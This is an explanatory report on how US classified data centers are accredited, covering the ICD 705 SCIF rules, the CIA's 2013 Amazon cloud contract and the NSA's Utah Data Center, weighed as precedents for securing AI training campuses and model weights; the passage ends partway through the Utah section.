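# Classified cloud regions and intelligence agency data centers as precedents for secure AI computing

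## How a classified computing facility gets approved

A classified computing facility is a building, or part of one, where a government allows computers to store and process secret information. Since about 2012, the United States and some of its allies have built these facilities on the scale of commercial data centers. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft run some of them and sell the computing to intelligence and defense agencies. Government bodies run others, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications, and the laboratories that design nuclear weapons.

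AI companies train their largest models on AI training campuses, which are sites of one or more data center buildings whose chips work together on a single model. These campuses now draw up to about a gigawatt. Training produces the model weights, a set of learned numbers that lets anyone who copies them run the model. Anyone who wants to keep the weights from a foreign intelligence service will eventually ask whether a campus could get the same approval as a classified data center. The answer depends first on what that approval consists of.

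### Secrets and the rooms that hold them

The US government grades classified information by the harm a leak would do. Under Executive Order 13526, officials mark information secret if they could reasonably expect its disclosure to cause serious damage to national security, and top secret if the damage would be exceptionally grave. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is classified intelligence information that agencies split into compartments, not a grade above top secret. To see the information in a compartment, a person needs approval for that compartment as well as an ordinary clearance.

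The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, restricts where SCI can be handled. Its Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 705, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), states: "All SCI must be processed, stored, used, or discussed in an accredited SCIF." A SCIF, or sensitive compartmented information facility, is a room, building or compound that the government has formally approved for SCI. The approval must come before any SCI goes in.

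ICD 705 does not cover collateral information, officials' term for classified information outside the compartments. *Modernizing the Secure Area* (Fisher, 2026), by a facility security manager at Honeywell Aerospace, describes a more common and less demanding kind of Defense Department room for it, with reinforced walls, heavy doors and alarms. A data center that holds only secret military data therefore need not be a SCIF. One that serves intelligence agencies at top secret almost certainly has to be, because so much of their material is SCI.

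### Two approvals

Physical accreditation is the government's formal approval of the space. The computers inside need a separate system authorization, which in the intelligence community is governed by ICD 503, the directive on managing risk in information systems. An official has assessors check the system against security controls, drawn largely from a catalogue that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as Special Publication 800-53, and then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The signed decision is called an "authority to operate". The catalogue includes physical controls, so the two reviews overlap, but an authority to operate does not accredit the space as a SCIF.

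Physical approval and system authorization are separate processes, as the rules for burglar alarms show. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC), the part of ODNI responsible for SCIF rules, publishes the working manual for ICD 705, *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021). According to the manual, if a SCIF's alarm system runs over a government network, the system that hosts it needs its own authority to operate from the agency's chief information officer, under the NIST 800-53 process, before the building is finished.

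On 12 June 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-12, a memorandum that tightened the rules for computing systems. It requires all national security systems to meet or exceed NIST's cybersecurity standards, with an exception involving the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body. According to National Law Review's *New Presidential Memorandum Imposes Sweeping Cybersecurity Requirements on National Security Systems* (2026), the memorandum also covers contractors that operate such systems for an agency.

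The Defense Department has its own labels for cloud services. Impact Level 6 marks an environment approved for secret data, and Impact Level 7 marks one for more highly classified data. Both labels describe the cloud environment, not the building's status as a SCIF.

A cloud region is a provider's group of data centers in one area, offered to customers as a unit. A classified region is normally air-gapped, with no connection to the public internet or to less classified networks except through specially controlled transfer points. Company announcements of classified regions usually cite ICD 503 or an Impact Level but not ICD 705. If the region really handles SCI, readers can infer that somebody accredited the space, but not which walls the accreditation covers, how large the accredited area is, or whether it came with exceptions.

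### From sponsor to accreditation letter

Three documents implement the directive. Two are standards: ICS 705-1 covers physical and technical security, and ICS 705-2 covers accreditation and sharing. The third, the Technical Specification, translates them into detailed requirements, such as wall types and alarm tests. Its current version, 1.5.1, dates from July 2021 and changed little beyond adding a chapter on officers of allied governments who work inside American SCIFs. *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026), a note for contractors from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, describes version 1.5.1 as still in force and a revision as forthcoming.

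Under ODNI's ICS 705-1, *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), all planning for a SCIF starts with sponsorship by an Accrediting Official, the government official who approves its design, construction security and final use. The head of each intelligence agency holds the power to accredit and may delegate it to one named person. Sponsorship requires a government need for the space, so a company cannot get a hall accredited by building it to the specification and hoping to find a customer later. NCSC also cautions that manufacturers may be wrong when they advertise prefabricated units as built to SCIF standards and ready to accredit without modification.

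The project team should contact the Accrediting Official before anyone designs the building, orders materials or awards contracts. The official and a site security manager, who is responsible for the project's security, assess the threats to the site, its vulnerabilities and the consequences of a breach. They consider who occupies the neighboring buildings and whether a country with strong technical spying capabilities has a diplomatic mission nearby. *Concept to Clearance* (Brown, Ramirez and Bonham, 2026), a briefing by designers at the engineering firm AECOM, gives the order of work as risk assessment, a first draft of the construction security plan, checklists for pre-construction and TEMPEST, concept approval, and only then the request for proposals sent to builders. TEMPEST refers to the rules and countermeasures against recovering information from the electromagnetic or other signals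 that equipment gives off.

The rest of the approval process depends on the construction security plan, which the site security manager writes and the Accrediting Official must approve before the sponsor awards a construction contract. The plan covers where the SCIF will be and what adjoins it, who may handle the drawings, how the builders buy, ship and store materials, who the workers are, and how entry to the site is controlled. The drawings may need to be classified, and ODNI forbids posting or sending them unencrypted over unprotected systems.

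In the design review that follows, the Accrediting Official approves the concept and the final design before construction starts, and a specialist called a certified TEMPEST technical authority reviews the plans and recommends countermeasures. ODNI advises planning any radio-frequency shielding at this stage because adding it later costs far more. Brown and colleagues advise architects to draw every detail and have the contractor build to the drawings, rather than simply telling the contractor to build to ICD 705.

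Neither the standard nor the specification's chapter on fixed facilities generally requires clearances for workers building a new SCIF inside the United States, so a project with thousands of electricians and pipefitters can avoid having to clear them all. ODNI does require US companies and US persons, which includes lawful permanent residents, though the Accrediting Official can admit other workers if the plan documents extra precautions. NCSC prefers citizens. The site security manager inspects periodically, controls access to the site and reports any departure from the plan to the Accrediting Official within three business days. Only projects abroad must have specially trained surveillance technicians watch uncleared crews. Renovation is stricter than new construction: workers who enter a SCIF already in operation need clearance to its level or a cleared escort, unless a barrier separates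 them from it.

Once the shell is up, the paperwork describes the facility as built. The main form is the fixed facility checklist, which records the perimeter, doors, alarms and any departures from the standard. Brown and colleagues place interim accreditation at this stage, along with testing, the installation of computers and furniture, and the final version of the checklist. They place final accreditation after a last review.

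ICS 705-2, ODNI's *Standards for the Accreditation and Reciprocal Use of Sensitive Compartmented Information* (2010), requires the Accrediting Official or a designee to inspect the site and review the checklist, operating procedures, emergency plan, construction security plan and any waiver requests. A TEMPEST review is also required, but a sweep for hidden listening devices is at the official's discretion. If everything is satisfactory, the official issues a letter that identifies the SCIF and its type, specifies whether people may discuss SCI in it, gives the effective date and lists every waiver.

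The agency's security authority periodically re-evaluates each accredited SCIF, which needs re-accreditation under current standards after a major modification or a change in the sensitivity of the work or the threat. In the first years after 2010, older SCIFs could keep running under older rules. ODNI moved to end that with a memorandum on 15 January 2025. According to Brown and colleagues, it told agencies to identify by the end of 2025 the upgrades each SCIF needed, and to complete them by the end of 2028. Fisher attributes the change to China and Russia's growing skill at intercepting electronic communications and stealing from sensitive sites.

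NCSC then withdrew the requirement for formal upgrade plans in a memo on 4 May 2026, according to Cushman & Wakefield. The firm interprets this as leaving contractors without a uniform deadline, though accredited facilities may still have to meet the coming revision. Fisher, writing two months later, still gives 2028 as the deadline but does not mention the memo. Cushman & Wakefield's account is probably the better guide because it discusses the memo directly, although it is a summary of a government document by a firm that advises on SCIF space.

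The same firm estimates that the whole process, from planning to accreditation, usually takes 12 to 24 months or longer. That range comes from the contractor market, where a typical SCIF is an office suite or a workshop, so it is a poor guide to how long a data center takes.

### Walls, doors, alarms and minutes

What a SCIF has to be made of depends mainly on two things: how people store SCI in it and what surrounds it.

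Under closed storage, all SCI goes into government-approved safes, while open storage allows it to stay out on desks, shelves and equipment inside the locked perimeter. Running servers can't be put into safes at night, so a computing hall would ordinarily need open storage or accreditation as a continuous operation, with staff on site 24 hours a day, seven days a week.

Security in depth means having outer layers of protection that make it more likely an intruder will be detected before reaching the SCIF. NCSC requires at least one such layer before an official may give credit for it. Qualifying layers include a military base or government compound, a contractor's compound with a dedicated response force of US persons, a building or surrounding office area with its own access controls and alarms, and a fenced compound with controlled gates. Security in depth is optional inside the United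 States and mandatory abroad. Where the Accrediting Official accepts it, the SCIF's walls may be lighter and guards may take longer to arrive.

| Type of SCIF in the United States | Suggested wall | Alarm response |
|---|---|---|
| Closed storage | Wall A: acoustic drywall | 15 minutes |
| Open storage with security in depth | Wall A: acoustic drywall | Within 15 minutes |
| Open storage without security in depth | Wall B or C: drywall with steel mesh or plywood | 5 minutes |

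Wall A is a good office partition. It has three layers of ⅝-inch gypsum board, one on the outside and two on the inside, on metal or wooden studs 16 inches apart, with sound-absorbing fill between the studs and sealant at top and bottom. It must run from the true floor to the true ceiling, past any raised floor or hung ceiling, and be painted for its full height so that a hole would show. Wall B adds steel mesh, welded or screwed to the studs every six inches. Wall C adds half-inch plywood, glued and screwed. Builders may use an existing brick, concrete or cinderblock wall if it is as strong. Floors and ceilings must give the same protection as walls. The specification also describes vaults with eight inches of reinforced concrete or quarter-inch steel plate, but an ordinary SCIF does not need one.

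Each SCIF has one primary door, with a government-approved combination lock and a deadbolt. Other doors may serve as secondary or emergency exits, and an emergency-only exit stays alarmed at all times. Steel doors are 1¾ inches thick with faces of at least 18-gauge steel. Roll-up doors, which a loading dock would need, must also be at least 18-gauge steel and bolt from the inside on both sides. NCSC discourages windows, and any window less than 18 feet above the ground needs alarms and protection against forced entry.

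Reviewers look closely at openings in the perimeter. A vent or duct larger than 96 square inches needs half-inch-thick steel bars six inches apart, or an approved grille, unless one of its dimensions is below six inches. An inspection port lets staff check that the bars are still there. Electrical service should enter at a single point, and pipes and cables that serve other spaces should not pass through without approval. Metal pipes, ducts and conduits that cross the perimeter may need a non-conducting section or grounding so that they do not carry signals out.

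NCSC requires shielding only where the TEMPEST authority calls for it, so Fisher overstates the rule in describing a finished SCIF as essentially a Faraday cage, a conducting enclosure that blocks radio signals. The decision depends on whether signals from the equipment would still be strong enough to pick up at the edge of the area the government can inspect. A room beside a public street may need foil in its walls, while the same room in the middle of a large guarded site may not. Brown and colleagues list the other usual measures as power filters, grounding, and separating cables that carry classified signals from cables that do not. These rules may change. *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction*, an article in the industrial-site trade magazine *Area Development*, predicted that the next revision would add TEMPEST and radio-frequency requirements.

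Acoustic rules are meant to stop people outside from overhearing conversations. The standard walls meet NCSC's Sound Class 3, which corresponds to a sound transmission class of 45. At that level, a listener outside may faintly hear loud speech but not understand it. A space where nobody discusses SCI does not need to meet the acoustic requirement, so an official could avoid one of the costlier features of an office SCIF by declaring a server hall a non-discussion area.

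Alarms must protect the SCIF whenever it is empty. The system needs 24 hours of backup power, and its motion sensors and high-security door switches must be installed to UL 2050, a commercial standard for protecting classified material. Testers walk throughout the space from different directions, taking four steps at one step per second, then pausing and repeating, and the alarm must trigger in at least three of every four trials. More than one false alarm in 30 days on any partition of the system requires a technical evaluation. If the alarm fails, people with SCI access must occupy the SCIF until it works again, or guards must watch the outside continuously.

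The response force must arrive within the 5 or 15 minutes shown in the table. Someone with SCI access must then come to inspect the interior within 60 minutes, unless the Accrediting Official sets another time. During normal hours, a doorway without a person checking faces needs an automated system that combines two of badge, PIN and biometric scan. NCSC limits the system's chance of admitting an unauthorized person to 1 in 10,000 and its chance of turning away an authorized one to 1 in 1,000.

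### Mitigations and waivers

Few buildings meet every requirement of the standard. One way to handle the gap is a mitigation, which achieves the same protection by a different method, such as a non-standard wall or an extra procedure. The Accrediting Official can approve a mitigation alone if they document that it protects at least as well as the standard requires. Some items, such as the combination lock in NCSC's example, allow no substitute because the standard is based on tests of that specific equipment.

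A SCIF needs a waiver when it cannot meet a standard and no mitigation makes up for the shortfall. The Accrediting Official can request a waiver, but only the head of the agency or one senior delegate can approve it, and ODNI bars the Accrediting Official from being that delegate. The request must state the standard, the mitigations considered, the remaining risk and the date by which the SCIF will comply. NCSC must be notified of every waiver within 30 days of approval.

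An agency needs a waiver to exceed the ICD 705 standard as well as to fall short of it. An official who wants thicker walls than the rules require has to document the risk that justifies them. The most likely reason is reciprocity, the practice of agencies accepting each other's approved rooms. If each agency could add its own requirements, it could also reject any room that didn't meet them, and ICD 705 replaced older rules partly to stop that.

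### Size, data centers and sharing

ICD 705 and its two standards set no maximum size for a SCIF and have no provision for data centers. The Technical Specification has a chapter on temporary, airborne and shipboard SCIFs, including tents, trucks and submarines. Its rules on risk, fixed construction and alarms do not cap floor area or electrical power. Under these rules, access control moves to the building's perimeter when a SCIF is an entire building, and the Accrediting Official decides from the scale of a project whether it needs a full-time site security manager. Area Development describes SCIFs that range from a shipping container to a whole building and counts data centers among them.

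The rules do not bar an official from approving a computing hall because it is very large. But they were plainly written for offices, with desks, telephones and conversations. The official has to decide case by case how they apply to a chilled-water main or a wall of exhaust fans, and especially to an AI hall with many times the power and cooling of an ordinary one.

When one intelligence agency has accredited a SCIF without waivers, reciprocal use requires the others to accept it as it stands, without accrediting it again. A Society of American Military Engineers briefing (SAME, 2024) lists this as a purpose of the Technical Specification. The requirement does not apply if the SCIF has a waiver for a standard it cannot meet, or if its accreditation is not the type the incoming agency needs. For example, an agency that needs open storage cannot rely on a closed-storage accreditation. When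 the types don't match, ODNI has the incoming tenant pay for the changes unless the parties agree otherwise. The two agencies' security authorities sign a co-use agreement, and the host remains responsible for the building's security.

Practice has lagged behind this. According to an article from AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals, the sponsoring agency acts as the owner of a SCIF and other agencies have to ask its permission to share it, even though a contractor often owns the room and the improvements that made it a SCIF. A commercial cloud region that several agencies use is in the same position, because the company owns the building and one agency holds the accreditation that the others rely on.

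## The CIA's 2013 cloud contract and Amazon's first top secret region

The first commercial cloud region for top secret data opened in the summer of 2014. Amazon built it for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which bought the service for all 17 US intelligence agencies through the Commercial Cloud Services (C2S) contract. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), now calls the region AWS Top Secret-East.

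The CIA did not speak publicly about the contract until June 2014, according to Nextgov's *CIA CIO Opens Up About Amazon Cloud* (2014). Most of what outsiders know about its terms comes from rulings on IBM's challenge to the award, which IBM brought after losing the competition. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), an arm of Congress that hears protests over federal contracts, and the US Court of Federal Claims both published rulings with some figures blacked out.

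### A copy of a public cloud on government premises

In 2011, leaders of the intelligence agencies argued over whether to build a cloud themselves or buy one. A former official told the magazine Government Executive (*The Details About the CIA's Deal With Amazon*) that money mattered less than speed and access to new technology. The agencies could probably have afforded to build, since they spent $8 billion on information technology in 2013, according to budget documents that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked. But "anybody can build a data center," the official said. The agencies wanted the steady improvements that commercial providers make to their clouds. Amazon made more than 200 in 2013.

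The CIA issued its request for proposals on 15 June 2012. Judge Thomas Wheeler (2013), in *Amazon Web Services, Inc. v. The United States*, writes that it sought a "custom clone" of the provider's public cloud. According to GAO's *IBM-U.S. Federal* (2013), the contractor would install a copy of its existing cloud on government premises, modify it where necessary, and operate it. It would be responsible for the network, storage, servers and the software that divides each server among users. Agencies would bring their own data and applications, and the system would add or remove computing capacity as each application required. Only a company that already ran a large public cloud could qualify.

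The government therefore supplied the site, and Amazon supplied the machines, which it owned and maintained as it does in its public data centers. According to AIwire's *Spy Agency Adding Capabilities to its AWS Cloud* (2015), Douglas Wolfe, the CIA's chief information officer, said in February 2015 that the agency gave Amazon only concrete pads and power. It is unclear from this paraphrase whether Amazon put up conventional buildings on the pads or delivered prefabricated units.

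Five companies bid by the July 2012 deadline. AT&T and Microsoft protested the qualification rules, and the CIA removed the language they objected to. Another bidder withdrew. The CIA then held discussions with Amazon, IBM and a third finalist. The third is not named in the rulings, but by elimination it was AT&T or Microsoft.

The evaluators rated Amazon's demonstration "very good" and IBM's "marginal". They also had more confidence in Amazon's past performance and judged its proposal low risk and IBM's high risk. IBM scored better on management and price. The CIA graded security only as pass or fail, and both companies passed. The CIA signed with Amazon on 14 February 2013.

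### What the $600 million ceiling measures

C2S was an indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity contract, which sets prices and terms in advance and lets the government place orders as it needs them. The $600 million figure that news coverage usually gives was the most agencies could order, and they had not committed to spend it.

GAO describes a contract with 270 days to reach initial operation, a four-year base period for ordering, and options for three and then two more years. The $600 million ceiling applied to the base period. Wheeler describes the same contract as having a five-year initial period and a possible life of ten years, which matches GAO's terms if the court counted the 270 days of setup and rounded up. Some reports, including *CIA's Amazon Private Cloud Now Online* (Sverdlik, 2014), spread the $600 million over all ten years, which GAO's account does not support.

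The rulings contain two other sets of prices, both official and both easy to misread.

| Figure | Amazon | IBM | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluated price | $148.06 million | $93.9 million | Setup plus six hypothetical sets of orders, over the base period |
| Guaranteed minimum | $25 million | $39 million | Least the government would pay for the first year of service |

The CIA used the evaluated price to compare bids. Each company set a fixed price for reaching initial operation, then used its own price list to calculate the cost of six sample workloads. The CIA added these up for the whole base period. Wheeler quotes the CIA official who chose Amazon describing the $54 million difference between the bids as "over five years". Washington Technology's *GAO sheds light on IBM-Amazon CIA battle* reported the totals as yearly bids, with a gap of $54 million a year, which the decisions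 contradict. Yearly bids would also have put the total well above the ceiling, because $148 million a year for nearly five years comes to about $700 million. Nextgov's *Inside the IBM/Amazon protest* carried a correction a week after GAO released its decision, explaining that the evaluated prices were neither yearly sums nor the value of the contract.

None of these figures is a construction cost. Amazon paid for the equipment up front and recovered the money as agencies used the service. According to GAO, the guaranteed minimum was meant to let a bidder recover part of its early infrastructure spending and carry less risk. Wolfe said that Amazon had "made a big investment", but neither he nor the company gave a figure. Dividing $600 million by an estimate of the region's size would not give a reliable cost per megawatt, because the $600 million was a spending limit and the region's size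 is unknown.

### IBM's protest and the court's reversal

IBM protested to GAO on 26 February 2013, twelve days after the award, mainly over price. One sample workload required clusters that could analyze 100 terabytes of data, running at full utilization. IBM's first bid priced a year of continuous processing, as the other bidders did, but its final bid priced a single 36-hour run. The CIA multiplied that run by 243 to fill the year, and after this and other adjustments IBM's total rose from $64.8 million to $93.9 million.

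In its decision of 6 June, GAO accepted that the CIA could insist on a full year. But the CIA did not know how long one run would take on Amazon's system, so it could not tell how much work each price would buy, and GAO found that the comparison lacked a common basis. GAO also found that the CIA had improperly relaxed a software rule for Amazon alone, and recommended reopening the competition. It rejected IBM's other main arguments, including that the CIA should have marked Amazon down for five reported outages in its public cloud during 2012.

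The CIA followed the recommendation, and Amazon sued on 24 July to stop it. According to Nextgov's *Judge rules for Amazon Web Services over IBM in CIA cloud case* (2013), both companies had submitted new bids by the time Wheeler heard arguments on 7 October. He ruled for Amazon the same day. In his written opinion, issued that month, he found that GAO never asked whether the errors had harmed IBM, and that IBM had no chance of winning on any fair reading of the bids. He also accused IBM of changing its price to create grounds for a protest, which IBM denied. IBM first announced that it would appeal, but by November a source close to the case expected it to drop the matter, according to CIO Australia's *Judge hits IBM in CIA cloud case*.

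The dispute was about how the CIA bought its cloud service. Neither ruling criticizes the plan to put a commercial provider's system on government premises, and Wheeler deferred to the CIA's judgment that Amazon's technology was better.

### From award to service

Service began in late July or the first days of August 2014. Nextgov's *CIA’s Amazon-Built Cloud Goes Live* (2014) reported in August that, according to an unnamed source, the cloud had come online the week before. The CIA and Amazon would not confirm it at the time. AWS has since given 2014 as the launch year, and Fortune's *Intelligence community loves its new Amazon cloud* (2015) gives August 2014.

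Counting 1 August as the start of service, the project took 533 days from award, or about seventeen and a half months. The rulings allow a rough estimate of how much of that time the litigation took.

| Period | Days | Status of Amazon's work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 to 26 February 2013 | 12 | Allowed |
| 26 February to 15 March 2013 | 17 | Stopped by an automatic stay |
| 15 March to 6 June 2013 | 83 | Allowed, after the CIA overrode the stay |
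| 6 June to 7 October 2013 | 123 | Stopped at an unknown date |
| 7 October 2013 to about 1 August 2014 | 298 | Allowed |

The row after GAO's decision is uncertain. When Amazon won in October, it said it looked forward to "resuming our work", so work had stopped by then. It probably stopped when the CIA decided to reopen the competition, between 6 June and the day Amazon sued. If so, the litigation halted work for 92 to 140 days, or three to four and a half months. The remaining time was 13 to 14½ months.

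That may overstate how long the build took. A company with a disputed contract has reason to delay ordering servers, and Government Executive reports that the CIA and Amazon went to work only after the October ruling. If Amazon did little before then, the build took just under ten months. That is close to the contract's 270 days, which would have ended on 4 July 2014 if the period had restarted on the day of the ruling. A fair estimate for the build is ten to fourteen months.

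The cloud was well short of complete when service began. Nextgov described it as far from its peak capability, and Wolfe said in June 2014 that robust service would take months longer. In February 2015, two years after the award, he announced "final operational capability" and said the region had been up and running in less than 18 months. That figure fits both the period from the award to first service and the sixteen months from the court ruling to his announcement, so it is unclear which milestone he meant.

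No public document gives the date on which the CIA authorized the system. On 24 June 2014, Wolfe told an Amazon conference that the agency was still testing the cloud against its own security standards, a process he called an "interesting sort of clash of cultures", according to FedTech's *The CIA Prepares to Launch Cloud Services* (2014). Nextgov's launch report, published five or six weeks later, describes the cloud as having met the intelligence community's standards for classified information, so the authorization, at least in an initial form, probably came in July. Every intelligence agency could take part in the security review before moving its data to the cloud.

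### Who vouches for the software

The CIA's request for proposals required the contractor to certify that it would undertake to keep any software it provided free of viruses. On 12 February 2013, two days before the award, the CIA agreed to limit this requirement to software that Amazon itself developed and provided. The certification therefore no longer covered the third-party products in Amazon's proposal, such as the open-source database MySQL and the operating system Red Hat Enterprise Linux.

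CIA officials admitted at GAO's hearing that they had thought Amazon was still certifying everything, and the contracting officer testified that he would have objected had they looked more closely. The agency then argued that the change hardly mattered because another requirement called for the whole system to be assessed under ICD 503, which includes controls against malicious code, and the contract incorporated Amazon's detailed plan for meeting those controls. GAO gave little weight to this argument, which the agency had made only after the protest. It also noted that the original clause would have required Amazon to report malicious code immediately.

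Wheeler sided with the CIA, agreeing that the clause was redundant and noting that the agency later dropped it. IBM had also proposed to give no warranties on third-party software, so the change gave Amazon only what IBM had sought for itself.

On security, as opposed to law, the CIA's later argument seems mostly right. A cloud provider can't honestly guarantee millions of lines of code that other people wrote, and signing a guarantee would not have made the code any safer. Testing the system and monitoring its behavior would do more. But GAO had the stronger argument on reporting. Amazon could have promised to tell the CIA quickly about problems in other people's software, even if it could not promise that there would be none.

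The clause covered software only, so it would not have helped with a tampered server or network switch. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Statement of Work (SOW)* (2020), a draft for the contract that would succeed C2S, instead required providers to submit questionnaires about their hardware and software suppliers, down to the third level of subcontractors. The government would use the answers to decide which risks to accept. This is a more realistic demand than a guarantee. An AI company would probably face it too, since its campus would be full of chips, network equipment and software from other firms.

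The problem also recurs for as long as the system runs. Wolfe told Gourley, in *CTOvision Interviews CIA CIO Doug Wolfe on Commercial Cloud Services*, that new features in Amazon's public cloud reached the intelligence agencies shortly afterward. Getting these updates was much of the reason for buying a commercial cloud, and it meant the system the CIA approved in 2014 would keep changing. Under the 2020 draft, the government decides which new services to assess first, based partly on the provider's available staff, which suggests that review was a bottleneck by then.

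### Why it was quick

C2S is good evidence that a commercial company can open a working top secret cloud in about a year once it is free to build. Several things helped, some of which an AI developer would lack.

Because the site already existed, Amazon did not have to buy land or wait for a utility to connect a new campus. The government also controlled the premises, which may have simplified the physical requirements if the Accrediting Official gave credit for security in depth. No source describes the perimeter, so it is unclear whether the CIA used that option.

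The design was also proven, because Amazon was copying a system that thousands of customers used, and the CIA could ask some of them about it. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory told the evaluators that its critical services on Amazon's cloud had never gone down, despite the outages that IBM complained about. An AI company copying its previous campus would have a similar advantage, though a smaller one if each generation of chips needs different power and cooling.

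The CIA's influence over approval probably helped too. It ran the purchase, tested the system and led the project for the other agencies. A private AI developer would first have to persuade an agency to sponsor its site. The CIA also wanted the cloud more than its users did at first. Wolfe admitted in February 2015 that adoption was behind where he had hoped, which AIwire attributes partly to lingering worries about security. By June 2015, according to Fortune, a senior NSA engineer was praising the cloud for helping agencies stuck on old systems to move off them, though he was speaking at an Amazon-sponsored event.

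The case's main weakness as a precedent is that the cloud's size is unknown. The CIA and Amazon both declined to describe its capacity when Government Executive asked, and no official or reported figure exists for its electrical power, floor area or number of servers. Wolfe called it "essentially a private AWS availability zone", which in AWS's usage means one or more data centers with their own power and networking. AWS now describes Top Secret-East as having several such zones, so either the region grew after 2015 or Wolfe was speaking loosely. The bidding documents don't settle the question, since their sample workload of thousands of machines was there to compare prices. If the site drew only a few megawatts, which nothing public rules out, building it in a year would be little evidence of how quickly a gigawatt campus could be built.

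No public source identifies the official who accredited the building or gives the date. GAO's decision cites ICD 503 but not ICD 705. Still, the 2020 draft describes C2S as serving data up to top secret/SCI, so someone must have accredited the space as a SCIF. It was most likely the CIA, because it sponsored the contract.

The same draft is much more explicit about the successor contract, which aims for "minimal or no" government facilities. It requires the provider to submit construction security plans and have its buildings accredited as SCIFs before the agreed date of initial operation. According to Bloomberg Government's *CIA Awards Secretive Multibillion-Dollar Cloud Computing Deal*, the CIA eventually awarded that contract to several companies for up to 15 years, after telling industry in 2019 that it might be worth "tens of billions" of dollars. A provider that has to find its own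 site and get it accredited is much closer to an AI company's position than Amazon was in 2013.

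## The NSA's Utah Data Center and its other computing buildings

The NSA runs the Utah Data Center for the intelligence agencies. Officials published its floor area, power and cost before construction began, whereas the power draw of Amazon's region for the CIA is not public. They classify the Utah center's storage capacity. Estimates range from about 12 exabytes to a yottabyte, according to Route Fifty's *Meltdowns zap NSA's giant new data center*, and the higher figure is more than 80,000 times the lower.

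The Utah Data Center stands on Camp Williams, a National Guard base in Bluffdale, about 25 miles south of Salt Lake City. *Electrical problems at NSA's new data warehouse* (McCombs and Foy, 2013) quotes Richard George, who had retired from the NSA two years earlier, calling it a "big file cabinet" that analysts elsewhere search. During testing in 2012 and 2013, the electrical system failed ten times and the opening was delayed. If security rules caused these problems, the same rules would probably cause worse ones at an AI campus with more than ten times the power.

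### Site, money and builders

The NSA needed a new site mainly because it was short of electricity. In 2006 the Baltimore Sun reported that the agency had used up what the local grid could supply to its headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland, and could not switch on several new supercomputers. *Spies like us* (LaPlante, Salt Lake Tribune, 2009) mentions that report and adds that the agency had wanted to spread out its computers since the September 2001 attacks. The NSA already knew Utah's National Guard through the Guard's linguist units.

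Colonel Scott Olson, the Guard's legislative liaison, told LaPlante that the two large power corridors crossing Camp Williams were a main attraction. The NSA also wanted a secure site with room to build. According to McCombs and Foy, NSA officials later said they picked Utah over 37 other locations because power was cheaper and land was easier to buy. A military base can also count as security in depth for a SCIF.

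Congress provided the first $181 million in a war-spending bill that President Obama signed in June 2009. DatacenterDynamics reported that $800 million had come in a $106 billion defense budget signed "last week". This was probably the same bill, since $106 billion is far too little for a year's defense budget. The NSA had requested $800 million for fiscal year 2010. The rest of the money came in yearly installments, as is usual for large military projects. The second was a request for $398.4 million in the Department of Defense's *FY 2011 Military Construction* list, and the fourth was $191.4 million, in the department's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2013 Budget Estimates* (2012).

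The US Army Corps of Engineers managed construction. In November 2009 it published a notice titled *Proposed Ownership Requirement for the Utah Data Center*, presumably about who could own the bidding companies. It announced the competition in February 2010 without reserving it for small businesses, according to HigherGov's *Utah Data Center* (2010), and by April it had five teams on a short list. The NSA bought the site's utilities separately, through a contract of up to five years with Utah's Military Installation Development Authority that it announced in May 2010 (NSA, 2010).

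On 24 September 2010 the Corps chose a joint venture of three construction companies, Balfour Beatty, DPR and Big-D. McAlvain's *Utah Data Center*, a contractor's project page, names KlingStubbins and Architectural Nexus as the design partners. The contract was design-build, meaning one team designs and constructs the building, so work can start on one part while engineers are still designing another. The Corps and the NSA broke ground on 6 January 2011.

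### Which cost figure to use

Reported costs for the Utah Data Center range from $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion, mostly because the figures date from different times and cover different expenses.

| Figure | Status | What it most likely covers |
|---|---|---|
| $1.25 billion, usually given as $1.2 billion | Official | The Corps' construction contract |
| $1.4 billion | Reported, 2013 | Construction, without the supercomputers |
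| $1.5 billion | Reported, 2013 | Probably construction plus other project costs |
| $1.6 billion to $1.7 billion | Planned or reported, 2009 and 2010 | The whole project, as estimated before the contract |

The most reliable figure for the Utah Data Center's construction cost is in the federal contract record that HigherGov reproduces, which lists a fixed-price award worth up to $1,251,343,793. The NSA rounded this down in its announcement, *Groundbreaking Ceremony Held for $1.2 Billion Utah Data Center* (2011). The Associated Press' *Gov't Whittles Bidders for NSA's Utah Data Center* (2010) gave a figure of $1.7 billion five months before the Corps signed the contract, and McCombs and Foy repeated it in 2013, when better figures existed. KSL's *Construction of NSA data center will bring boost to Utah economy* quotes a local estimate of $1.6 billion to $2 billion from about the same time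 as the Associated Press report.

The Wall Street Journal put the cost at $1.4 billion without the Cray supercomputers, according to The Register's *NSA data centre launch delayed as power surges 'melt metal, zap racks'*. For a similar project at Fort Meade, the Defense Department added 5 percent for contingencies and then 5.7 percent for the government's supervision. The same additions would take the Utah contract to about $1.39 billion, close to the Journal's figure. The separate utilities contract could account for some or all of the gap between $1.39 billion and $1.5 billion, but nobody has published its full value.

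Reasonable figures are therefore $1.25 billion for the main contract, which is official, and about $1.4 billion for all construction, which is an estimate consistent with press reports. Neither includes the computers. Adding up the yearly budget requests would not give a better total, because the later ones were for money, not for new authority to build. If the $800 million was the amount Congress authorized, some of the later funding went to work already counted in it.

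### A small computer floor in a large plant

The familiar figure of 1 million square feet for the Utah Data Center leaves out 500,000 square feet of support facilities. According to Nextgov's *Army awards $1.2 billion contract for NSA data center in Utah* (2010), the Army Corps of Engineers divided the project in 2010 into 100,000 square feet of raised floor for the computers, 900,000 for offices and technical support, and 500,000 for support facilities, which makes 1.5 million in total.

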